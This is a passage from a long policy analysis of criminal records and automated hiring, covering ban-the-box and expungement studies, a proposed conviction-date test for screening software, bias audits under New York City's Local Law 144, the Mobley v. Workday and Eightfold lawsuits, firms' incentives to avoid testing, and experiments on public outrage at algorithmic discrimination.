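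The laws may also do little for the people they are meant to help. Kaestner and Wang cite a study of Minneapolis–St. Paul in which 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016, despite the ban. Studies of Seattle and Massachusetts found no gains in employment or earnings for people with records, though another study found that they got more public-sector jobs.

*Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) uses one employer's own files. The University of Texas Medical Branch removed the question about criminal records from its forms in 2014 and told interviewers not to ask it, but still checked records after making a conditional offer. Across 22,946 applications that reached this stage, people with records made up about the same share after the change as before. Offers to people convicted of drunk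 driving fell slightly.

Offers did not fall most for the offences that the employer had disliked most when it knew about them. Weiss and colleagues therefore think managers were more likely to have given more weight to personality traits that go with some offences than to have ignored the ban. The files did not record race, and the study had no comparison group because the new policy applied to every job at once.

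The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights, objects that critics blame these laws for employers' racial discrimination. It is certainly illegal for an employer to guess from an applicant's race that he has a conviction, but a Black applicant with a clean record who never gets a call has no way of knowing that this happened.

The studies provide strong evidence that some employers use race to guess who has a criminal record when they first screen applicants, but weak evidence that this lowers Black men's employment overall. They also provide little evidence that hiding a record for a few weeks helps many people with convictions get jobs.

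### Clearing a record for good

Sealing and expungement should work better, because the employer doesn't find out about the record later. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) found that people's wages rose by more than 22% within a year of expungement, compared with their previous path, mostly because people without jobs found work and people with little work found steadier or better-paid jobs. People whose records were expunged also had very low crime rates afterwards. But only 6.5% of those eligible obtained expungement within five years.

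People who go to court to clear their records may do so because they are about to look for work, so some of the rise in their wages might have happened anyway. Automatic clearing avoids this problem because nobody has to apply.

*Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one county in Texas to federal tax records. People who had been charged but had no convictions on record had clear background reports after seven years, but their employment did not improve. Nor did employment improve in Maryland when convictions passed the seven-year limit. Pennsylvania automatically sealed millions of charges that hadn't led to convictions, but people whose records were sealed did no better than people who had to wait because they owed court fines.

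Gig work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app, was the exception. The share of people doing it rose by 0.4 percentage points once their reports no longer showed a record, more than doubling a very low starting rate. Gig platforms usually check criminal records but not work histories. Agan and colleagues therefore suspect that a charge does lasting damage by causing gaps in employment and pushing people into temporary jobs, which leaves them with a poor work history even after the record disappears years later.

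The Pennsylvania sealings coincided with the pandemic, which makes that result less reliable. The Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign that helped fund the research, has called for more work on convictions and on other years. But a separate study of automatic expungement in four states, reviewed by the U.S. Department of Labor, also found no significant effect on employment. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) states that sealing laws improve employment, but the studies of automatic clearing do not support this for conventional jobs. Chien (2025) found that automatic clearing could reach people whom petitions had failed to help, but that states fell far short of fully following their own laws.

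### When software doesn't get the record

Not knowing something can make people fairer. In *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023) use the term "deliberate ignorance" for choosing not to seek available information. Orchestras that held auditions behind a screen increased their proportion of women. American courts generally exclude a defendant's criminal record when deciding guilt, but allow it to influence the sentence.

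At an audition, a screen hides almost everything about a musician except the playing, but a job application with the criminal record removed still includes a name, an address and a work history. Hertwig and colleagues warn that an algorithm can combine such details to infer what its designers have hidden. Deliberate ignorance therefore reduces bias only if the remaining information doesn't reveal what was removed.

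Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a warehouse's applicants have been in prison. Of these, 60% have a long gap in employment and 45% live in a particular district. Among the other applicants, the shares are 10% and 15%. If gaps and addresses are unrelated within each group, 2.7% of all applicants have been in prison, have a gap and live in the district. Another 1.35% have the same gap and address but have never been in prison. The probability that someone with both features has been in prison is therefore

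2.7 / (2.7 + 1.35) = 67%

The system doesn't have to calculate this probability. If former prisoners left the job sooner in the past, a system trained to predict length of stay will give a low score to people with gaps from that district. A third of those people have never been in prison. Some of them may have been ill or looking after a parent, but the system can't distinguish them from former prisoners without the record. Human employers in Agan and Starr's experiment did not react significantly to a one-year gap, but a trained system will use any pattern that improves its predictions.

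Hertwig and colleagues recommend testing a blinded system under the conditions in which people use it, rather than assuming it is fair. They also propose "inference minimization", which means specifying what an algorithm may not infer as well as what data it may not have.

An auditor can apply this idea to hiring by obtaining applicants' criminal records separately and withholding them from the system. If applicants with convictions still score lower than applicants with the same skills and experience, the system is penalising something associated with a record. The auditor can then remove the employment gap or change the address to find out which detail is responsible. Nobody could run this test on a manager who guesses from race, so hiding a record may work better with software than with people if someone tests the software.

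Hiding the record also makes it harder to expose a conflict between the firm and society. If the conviction never enters the system, a tester can't delete it to see whether the decision changes, and the firm never has to decide how much a fifteen-year-old theft should count.

### Giving the system a rule

A regulator could instead let the system use the record but require it to take account of the offence, how long ago it happened and the job. The Texas medical employer wrote such rules for its staff. Theft counted heavily for jobs with access to valuable property, and a drunk-driving conviction from the past three years ruled out driving jobs. Officials had to give most weight to the past seven years and assess each person individually.

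For software, the rule could be a formula:

deduction = s × r × 2^(−t/h)

Here s is the number of points for the offence, r is its relevance to the job on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the number of years since the conviction, and h is the number of years the deduction takes to halve. Suppose a theft counts for 20 points, its relevance to warehouse work is 0.8 and h is three years. The deduction is 12.7 points after one year, 4 after six and 0.5 after fifteen. The warehouse applicant scores 66 without his conviction and needs 62, so he would pass once six years have passed since the conviction. The system in the earlier example deducted 8 points after fifteen years and rejected him.

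The formula does not determine the right value of h. Studies of reoffending can help, but a regulator also has to decide how much risk an employer should accept to give people another chance. Once someone writes the number down, others can dispute it.

An employer could put the rule in a language model's instructions, but the model might not follow it consistently. It would be safer to have the model score the application without the record and let a few lines of ordinary code make the deduction. Even then, the model might have marked the applicant down for time out of work, in which case the firm would be penalising him twice.

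### The conviction-date test

Whatever the rule says, a tester can find out how a system treats old convictions by changing only the date of the conviction. This is a counterfactual query repeated at many dates:

1. Collect realistic applications for one job, including many near the cut-off, and run them without a conviction.
2. Add the same conviction to each, dated one year ago, and run them again.
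3. Repeat with older dates, up to perhaps 20 years.
4. Plot the share of applications that pass against the age of the conviction, with a horizontal line for the share that pass without one.
5. Repeat for other offences and jobs, and with names that suggest different races.

The penalty at each age is the distance between the curve and the line. These invented results show three possible patterns:

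| Years since conviction | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 22% | 20% |
| 3 | 42% | 36% | 20% |
| 5 | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| 7 | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| 15 | 42% | 59% | 60% |
| No conviction | 60% | 60% | 60% |

System A ignores the age of the conviction and is the most lenient of the three in the first year and the harshest after fifteen. System B gradually discounts old convictions. System C ignores them after seven years, a cutoff perhaps copied from a legal reporting limit. A system that always returned 60% would not be using the conviction.

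The tester has to keep each application believable. A prison sentence last year would conflict with an unbroken work history, so it is easier to vary the date of a conviction that led only to a fine or probation. A 35-year-old can't have an adult conviction from 20 years ago, so the longest intervals need older applicants. The test also needs many applications. With 1,000 for each conviction date, chance could easily produce a difference of two percentage points between unrelated samples. Using the same applications for every date reduces this problem.

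If the curves for Black and white names differ, the system reduces the penalty for the same conviction sooner in one group than in the other. This is a sign of disparate treatment that an average over all dates might hide.

The curve can also help show when the interests of the firm and society conflict. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a possible $150,000 loss, they disagree about hiring the man only between the second and sixth years after his conviction. If the system rejects people like him in those years because of the conviction, it reflects a real conflict. If it still does so after fifteen years, the firm is losing money too, and its owner should want to correct the system.

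Agan and colleagues asked 505 hiring professionals to imagine that they were about to make an offer to a well-qualified candidate when they learned of a drug or theft charge from between one and ten years ago. For a one-year-old misdemeanor theft charge that hadn't led to a conviction, 62% would not have hired the candidate. For seven-year-old convictions, between 15% and 35% would have refused, depending on the offence. Six years after their last charge or conviction, people with a record in the Texas county the researchers studied were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population. Some of the professionals may therefore have been too cautious about older records, but they were answering a survey about imagined candidates.

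There are few, if any, published tests of this kind on language models. Audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly vary names, as Gao and colleagues did, or other signs of race and gender. Such audits don't show whether a popular model treats a theft from fifteen years ago differently from one last year.

### Using both approaches

A firm could let software weigh the record while hiding it from the manager. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that algorithms can give people recommendations without revealing information that might bias them. The system would apply the written rule and tell the warehouse manager only whether the applicant had passed. The manager would have less reason to guess from race whether an applicant had a record, because he would know that the system had already weighed any convictions.

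In New York City, a firm could do this only after making a conditional offer, because the law forbids it to consider convictions earlier. The first screening would have to run without the record, and an auditor would need to check whether the system was inferring it. A second system could then apply the rule to anyone with a conviction who had received an offer. By then the firm has already said it wants the person, so if it withdraws the offer, the record is the likely reason.

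## Who is allowed to look

The conviction-date test requires putting the same application through a system many times. The warehouse applicant can't do this. He has a rejection letter, and he may not know that software read his application. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that experts cite this ignorance as one reason few applicants have sued over AI screening, although surveys suggest that more than 80% of US employers use such tools.

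### What each party can see

| Who | What they can usually examine | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Applications, scores, its own settings, whom it hired and how they performed | The vendor's model and training data |
| Software vendor | The model, its training data and its own tests | Free use of customers' data, and records of how recruits performed |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the client hands over | Freedom to choose the question or publish the answer |
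| Regulator | Records it has the legal power to demand | Knowledge of which employers use which tools |
| Applicant suing in court | Whatever a judge orders others to produce | Confidential legal advice, including some tests |
| Researcher | Public models, and employers' replies to fictitious applications | The employer's instructions, cut-off and data |
| Rejected applicant | The rejection letter | Almost everything else |

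When an employer buys its hiring system from a vendor, the vendor knows how the model works, but only the employer knows who turned out to be good at the job. An auditor would need information from both to trace a gap between groups to its cause.

Researchers have some legal freedom to investigate without permission. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington, DC, ruled that researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious profiles would not be committing a crime under the main federal hacking law, even though the sites' terms of service forbade such profiles. But a researcher who sends an employer fictitious applications sees only the replies, and one who tests a public language model has to guess what instructions employers give it.

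### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City tried to give outsiders more information through Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

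The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects or rejects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of everyone in the data, then calculates

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median / people in the group

and divides each group's scoring rate by the highest group's rate.

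The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 54 of the men and 46 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85, which is above 0.8. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

The summary can also mislead because an auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the ratios may not describe any one employer's applicants. The law doesn't require results for age, disability or criminal records, so the warehouse applicant would learn nothing about how the system treats convictions. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.43 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a discrimination lawsuit.

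The employer also does not have to publish the target, the inputs or any counterfactual queries. In the economists' theoretical model, even disclosing the whole selection rule achieved nothing without the training data and procedure. A table of ratios reveals less than the rule. A reader can see a gap but cannot tell whether it comes from prejudice, a careless choice of target or a real conflict between profit and fairness.

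### How employers can decide they are outside the law

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if its score, classification or recommendation is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city interpreted this narrowly, counting a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a résumé can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. Yet in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people who made the final decision copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly.

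For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%). Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no covered tool or decided that their tool was exempt, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

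In a longer search, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits. *Auditing the Audits* covers all 116 they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, in a city with many thousands of employers, and describes extensive difficulties in finding them. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises work with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that nobody can expect job seekers to find or use these documents.

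New York City did little to check whether employers followed its AI hiring law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, described the first two years of enforcement as "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and reviewed employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies.

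The city had relied on complaints and received only two in that time. This is unsurprising, because the applicants with the most reason to complain are the ones nobody told about the tool. The fines are also small for a large employer, at $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although they can accumulate daily. The city has promised to improve enforcement.

### Suing the vendor

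A lawsuit can in principle force a company to disclose what a public summary leaves out. The most important test so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed on 21 February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, and he says employers using Workday's platform rejected all of the more than 100 applications he had made since 2017. He submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

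Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. In January 2024 the court dismissed his first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but it allowed him to try again. In his new complaint, he argued that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and Mobley said that Workday's customers had given it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

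Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She asked Workday to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. Mobley graduated from Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges in the tests by Karvonen and Marks.

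The ruling settled only that Mobley's account, if true, could make Workday liable. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a "collective" of people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its tools had allegedly declined to recommend. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) bases the decision on one question that mattered to all of them: whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants. At this stage the plaintiffs mainly needed plausible allegations, and certification mainly allowed the court to notify others and invite them to join. More than 15,000 people have joined.

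On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the plaintiffs to use California's discrimination law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software treats things such as employment gaps as proxies for illness or disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim for procedural reasons. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

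In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that applicants cannot, so this part of the case could still fail even if the software disadvantages older applicants.

### What the Workday case has disclosed

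The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to advise the company. Workday had also published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests did not oblige it to reveal the results. A vendor can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret.

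Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. The customers own that data under their contracts with Workday, according to CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution. She did order Workday to produce the reports it files with the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring.

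The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame for the lack of evidence. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, but by January 2026 they had not subpoenaed any third party. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin wrote that evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

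On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, so that each of its 15,000 members would have to sue alone, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of the members. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

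These arguments come from one side, but they show how lack of access can decide a case. The people who joined the case can't prove that the software scored them, because employers and vendors hold the records. Without those records, they may lose the right to sue together, and few could afford to investigate alone.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same experience, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That is what one would expect if the feature made no difference, but applicants' accounts of rejection are a poor test because most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful. A better test would compare the gap in success rates between older and younger applicants at the 112 employers with the gap at the others. This would require applicants' ages and results from both groups of employers.

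After almost four years, outsiders know a fair amount about how the product works. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Another, Spotlight, measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these tools, and each customer decides which to switch on. The November filings do not show how many people employers rejected because of the software, and no court has ruled on whether it disadvantages anyone.

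### Asking for the file

Job applicants are suing Eightfold AI, another vendor, in a case that does not require them to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in California in January 2026, they say the company gathered information about them and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well they were likely to do. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes the issue as whether such scoring triggers the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law on background reports. Eightfold has denied collecting data from social media and says it relies on what candidates share or its customers provide.

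If the applicants are right, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of his score before rejecting him because of it, as it must with a background report. The warehouse applicant might then learn that the system had dated his conviction to 2021 instead of 2011.

He would still know little about how the system worked. The Act generally lets people see their own files but excludes "risk scores or predictors", so his best chance of seeing the score would be in the copy from the employer. Even then, he could not tell from a score of 2 out of 5 what he would have scored without the conviction, or how other people with convictions had fared. Through the lawsuit, applicants could learn that software had assessed them and what the result was, which is more than most of them know now.

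### Why a firm may prefer not to test

The employer and the vendor have the best access to the system, but they may not want to test it. If a test finds that the system rejects women much more often than men, a woman who sues can use the result to show the disparity and to argue that the firm knew of it and did nothing.

Fixing the problem also carries a risk. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after seeing that white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact lawsuit. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the decision leaves employers free to audit a system and change it for future applicants. A cautious company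 lawyer might still advise against an audit because of the evidence it would create.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. A firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its system has an unlawful disparity, for which past applicants could claim $4 million. If it never tests, the applicants would have only a 5% chance of proving this. A test costs $30,000 and would detect any disparity. Fixing one would cost $300,000, and applicants who obtained the test results would have a 30% chance of winning. The expected costs are:

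- without a test, 0.2 × 0.05 × $4,000,000 = $40,000
- with a test, $30,000 + 0.2 × ($300,000 + 0.3 × $4,000,000) = $330,000

A firm that cares only about money will not test its automated hiring decisions. This is itself a conflict between the firm and society, and it keeps other conflicts hidden.

Confidentiality makes bias testing less risky for firms, but under the Workday ruling, a firm that tests to improve its product may get less protection than one that only wants to know its legal risk. Workday's data was confidential because lawyers had chosen it to give legal advice, and because Workday had neither used the tests for business purposes nor sent the data to a regulator. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing.

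### Punishing ignorance or protecting audits

In *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020), law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa proposes that if an employer fails to audit its automated hiring system for disparate impact and correct any it finds, a court could treat this as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent. Such evidence is enough to support a claim unless the employer rebuts it. Ajunwa calls this doctrine "discrimination per se" and compares it to accident law, where breaking a safety rule can itself establish negligence. She also suggests giving applicants a right to see the information a system used about them, much as the Eightfold plaintiffs now demand.

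The proposal would change the burden of proof in cases like Mobley's. An applicant who cannot get the data could point to the missing audit, and the employer, which can get the data, would have to respond. Applicants could also seek more money, because federal law allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact alone.

One objection to Ajunwa's rule is that it would in effect punish carelessness as if it were prejudice. A firm may skip an audit to save money or because it has never heard of one, without wanting to exclude women. A firm could also satisfy the rule with a weak audit, such as the simple kind of test that every model passed in the study by Karvonen and Marks. The rule would therefore need a standard for adequate audits.

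Another approach is to protect firms that test themselves for discrimination, as US lending law already does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of certain voluntary tests out of court if it takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation. The protection covers tests that create new information, such as sending in matched pairs of fictitious customers, but not analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring might cover counterfactual queries but not a count of how many women the firm had rejected.

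In the invented example, suppose that protecting the results keeps the applicants' chance of winning at 5% after a test. Ajunwa's rule, by contrast, raises their chance to 50% if the firm hasn't tested:

| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $40,000 | $330,000 |
| Protected results | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| Ajunwa's rule | $400,000 | $330,000 |
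| Both | $400,000 | $130,000 |

Protection alone isn't enough here, because a firm that never tests is so unlikely to lose in court. Ajunwa's rule is only just enough on its own, and combining the two gives the firm the strongest reason to test. Protection may make hiring fairer without exposing anything, because past applicants lose access to the best evidence of what happened to them and the public may never hear of the disparity.

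### The federal retreat

Federal regulators could demand the records that applicants can't get, and for a while they took an interest in automated hiring. In a 2024 brief supporting Mobley, the EEOC argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of employers, as Epstein Becker Green reported.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations based on the doctrine. One concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and so fell harder on women. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a federal court dismissed the lawsuit on 25 November 2025 because she had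 no standing to challenge the agency's priorities. The court suggested that she could sue Amazon herself.

The government also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 document that is the source of the 0.8 threshold and the subject of the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records showing how their selection methods affect people by race and sex, so withdrawing them could leave future applicants with less evidence and without a familiar benchmark. New York City's audits would continue because the city defines the impact ratio in its own rules.

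Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, but private plaintiffs have far less power than the EEOC to obtain records.

### State and European rules

Some states are moving in the opposite direction, although most of their new rules deal more with liability than with access. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In Connecticut, a law that took effect on 1 October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Applicants there still have to find out what the software did.

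In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI that would have required employers to assess their systems for discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's rules come closest to dealing with the incentive not to test. Since 1 October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. This is a milder version of Ajunwa's proposal, because a missing audit can count against the employer but doesn't create a presumption of intent. From 1 January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses to notify applicants of automated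 hiring decisions and give them some access to information about those decisions.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Vendors will have to document their systems, examine their training data for bias and build in automatic record-keeping. Regulators will be able to demand the documents. The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

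EU data protection law gives job applicants a right that American applicants mostly lack. If a fully automated decision has serious effects on them, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court said it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual query measures. It said that giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company says the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

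An employer may reply that its decisions aren't fully automated because a recruiter signs off on them. The same court made this harder to argue in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If a European warehouse relied that heavily on a vendor's score, a rejected applicant would have a good case for asking what his score would have been without the conviction.

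## How people react to discrimination by machine

If a regulator gets the records and a newspaper reports that a firm's screening system marks women down, little will change unless people object. Psychologists have tested whether people notice and object to discrimination by a machine, and the results seem to conflict. People see bias more readily in a machine than in themselves, but they are less angry at a machine that discriminates than at a person who does.

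### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

The first result comes from nine experiments in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024). One of the researchers describes the tasks in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, for example on how trustworthy a driver seemed or how likely they would be to rent a property. They saw relevant facts, such as star ratings, along with something that should not have mattered, either a photograph showing the driver's age, gender and attractiveness or a name suggesting that the host was Black or white.

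The researchers then showed each participant a summary of either the participant's own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on them. They pointed out the irrelevant feature and asked how much it had influenced the ratings. Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the ratings attributed to the algorithm were actually the participant's own. The result also held when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the answers of someone else who had seen the same ratings, and when they belonged to the disadvantaged group themselves.

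Participants saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in those of an algorithm trained on their own. The researchers explain this by a "bias blind spot" that people have about their own decisions. People who check their own decisions for bias look for prejudiced thoughts and, like the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings, find none. When they check somebody else's decisions, they can only look at the pattern of choices, where bias is easier to see. Participants did not think that star ratings had influenced the algorithm's decisions more than their own, so they were not simply exaggerating every influence on the algorithm.

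In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so when they thought the ratings came from an algorithm, and the corrected ratings were less biased as a result.

A firm could use this effect by training a simple model on the warehouse manager's past decisions and showing him its choices. He might then see that it rejects almost everyone with a conviction, however old, though he would deny doing so himself. But a manager has more at stake than someone rating strangers' flats, and the researchers had told participants which bias to look for. People may overlook a machine's influence when nobody points it out. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had changed their judgments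 by the same amount.

### Less outrage at a machine than at a person

The second result comes mainly from eight studies in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022). Most of them used a story about AeonTech, an invented software company that hires almost no women. In the usual version, an outside audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where each applicant receives one to five stars and women systematically receive fewer than men. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the stars, and others that an algorithm did.

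In the first study, 230 people answered on scales from 0 to 100. They rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 and the specialist's at 72. They also thought the algorithm was more objective (51 against 25) and its ratings slightly less discriminatory (80 against 89), although both had treated women the same way.

Among the 770 people in the second study, outrage averaged 61 toward the algorithm and 73 toward the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how prejudiced participants thought each was. Bigman and colleagues conclude that people react to the motive behind discrimination as well as to the harm, and that they see machines as less motivated by prejudice.

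The first 240 participants in this study showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely, but five further experiments also found less outrage at algorithms. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations in a roughly representative British sample of about 1,500 people, and as large as 0.80 in a much smaller study of racial discrimination. The effect seems real, but its size is uncertain. Outrage at the algorithm was still considerable, at 61 out of 100.

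Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain why people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage averaged 6.2 out of 7 for discrimination by an algorithm and 6.6 for discrimination by a person, and the gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI. The employees were about equally likely in both cases to want the company to apologise, investigate and try to hire more women, so a small difference in anger may not change what people want a firm to do.

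The researchers also asked 225 men whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination. Support for liability averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a person had. The gap may reflect the legal standard rather than leniency, because the researchers had explained that such a claim requires discriminatory intent, and it is reasonable to doubt that an algorithm shows any. They did not ask about disparate impact, so the result is discouraging mainly for applicants who have to convince a jury of disparate treatment.

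Firms also get less credit when a machine treats women well. In another study, participants compared two companies that hired unusually many women. They gave the company that used an algorithm an average positive rating of 42, and the one that relied on a person 51. A firm that repairs its screening system may therefore gain less goodwill than one that replaces a prejudiced manager.

### What restores the outrage

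If people are less angry at an algorithm because it seems to have no motive, learning about the people who made it should make them angrier. Bigman and colleagues tested this with 783 people. Some read that the algorithm came from a company run by men, where women were paid less and faced a hostile workplace. Others read that it came from a company run by women that treated both sexes equally. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

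| Who discriminated | Outrage |
|---|---|
| A person | 5.85 |
| An algorithm made by a sexist company | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no information about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm made by an egalitarian company | 4.96 |

The algorithm from the sexist company provoked as much outrage as the person did. This suggests that records of who chose a system's target, and why, could affect public reactions more than a table of impact ratios. The finding also gives firms an easy way to reduce criticism, because a vendor could publicise the diversity of its programmers without making its system any fairer.

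When researchers described the algorithm as humanlike, writing that it formed its own tastes and opinions, 737 participants rated it as more prejudiced than an algorithm described as a calculating tool (60 against 46 out of 100). Their outrage, however, was 52 in both cases. The researchers suggest that people may also trust and forgive humanlike machines more readily, which would cancel out the effect of the apparent prejudice on outrage.

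People may also blame the company even if they excuse its algorithm. In one study, 458 participants rated their outrage at AeonTech twice, first after learning how it screened applicants and again after learning that the screening discriminated against women:

| Who screened applicants | Outrage before | Outrage after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 24 | 65 | 41 |
| Person | 11 | 60 | 49 |

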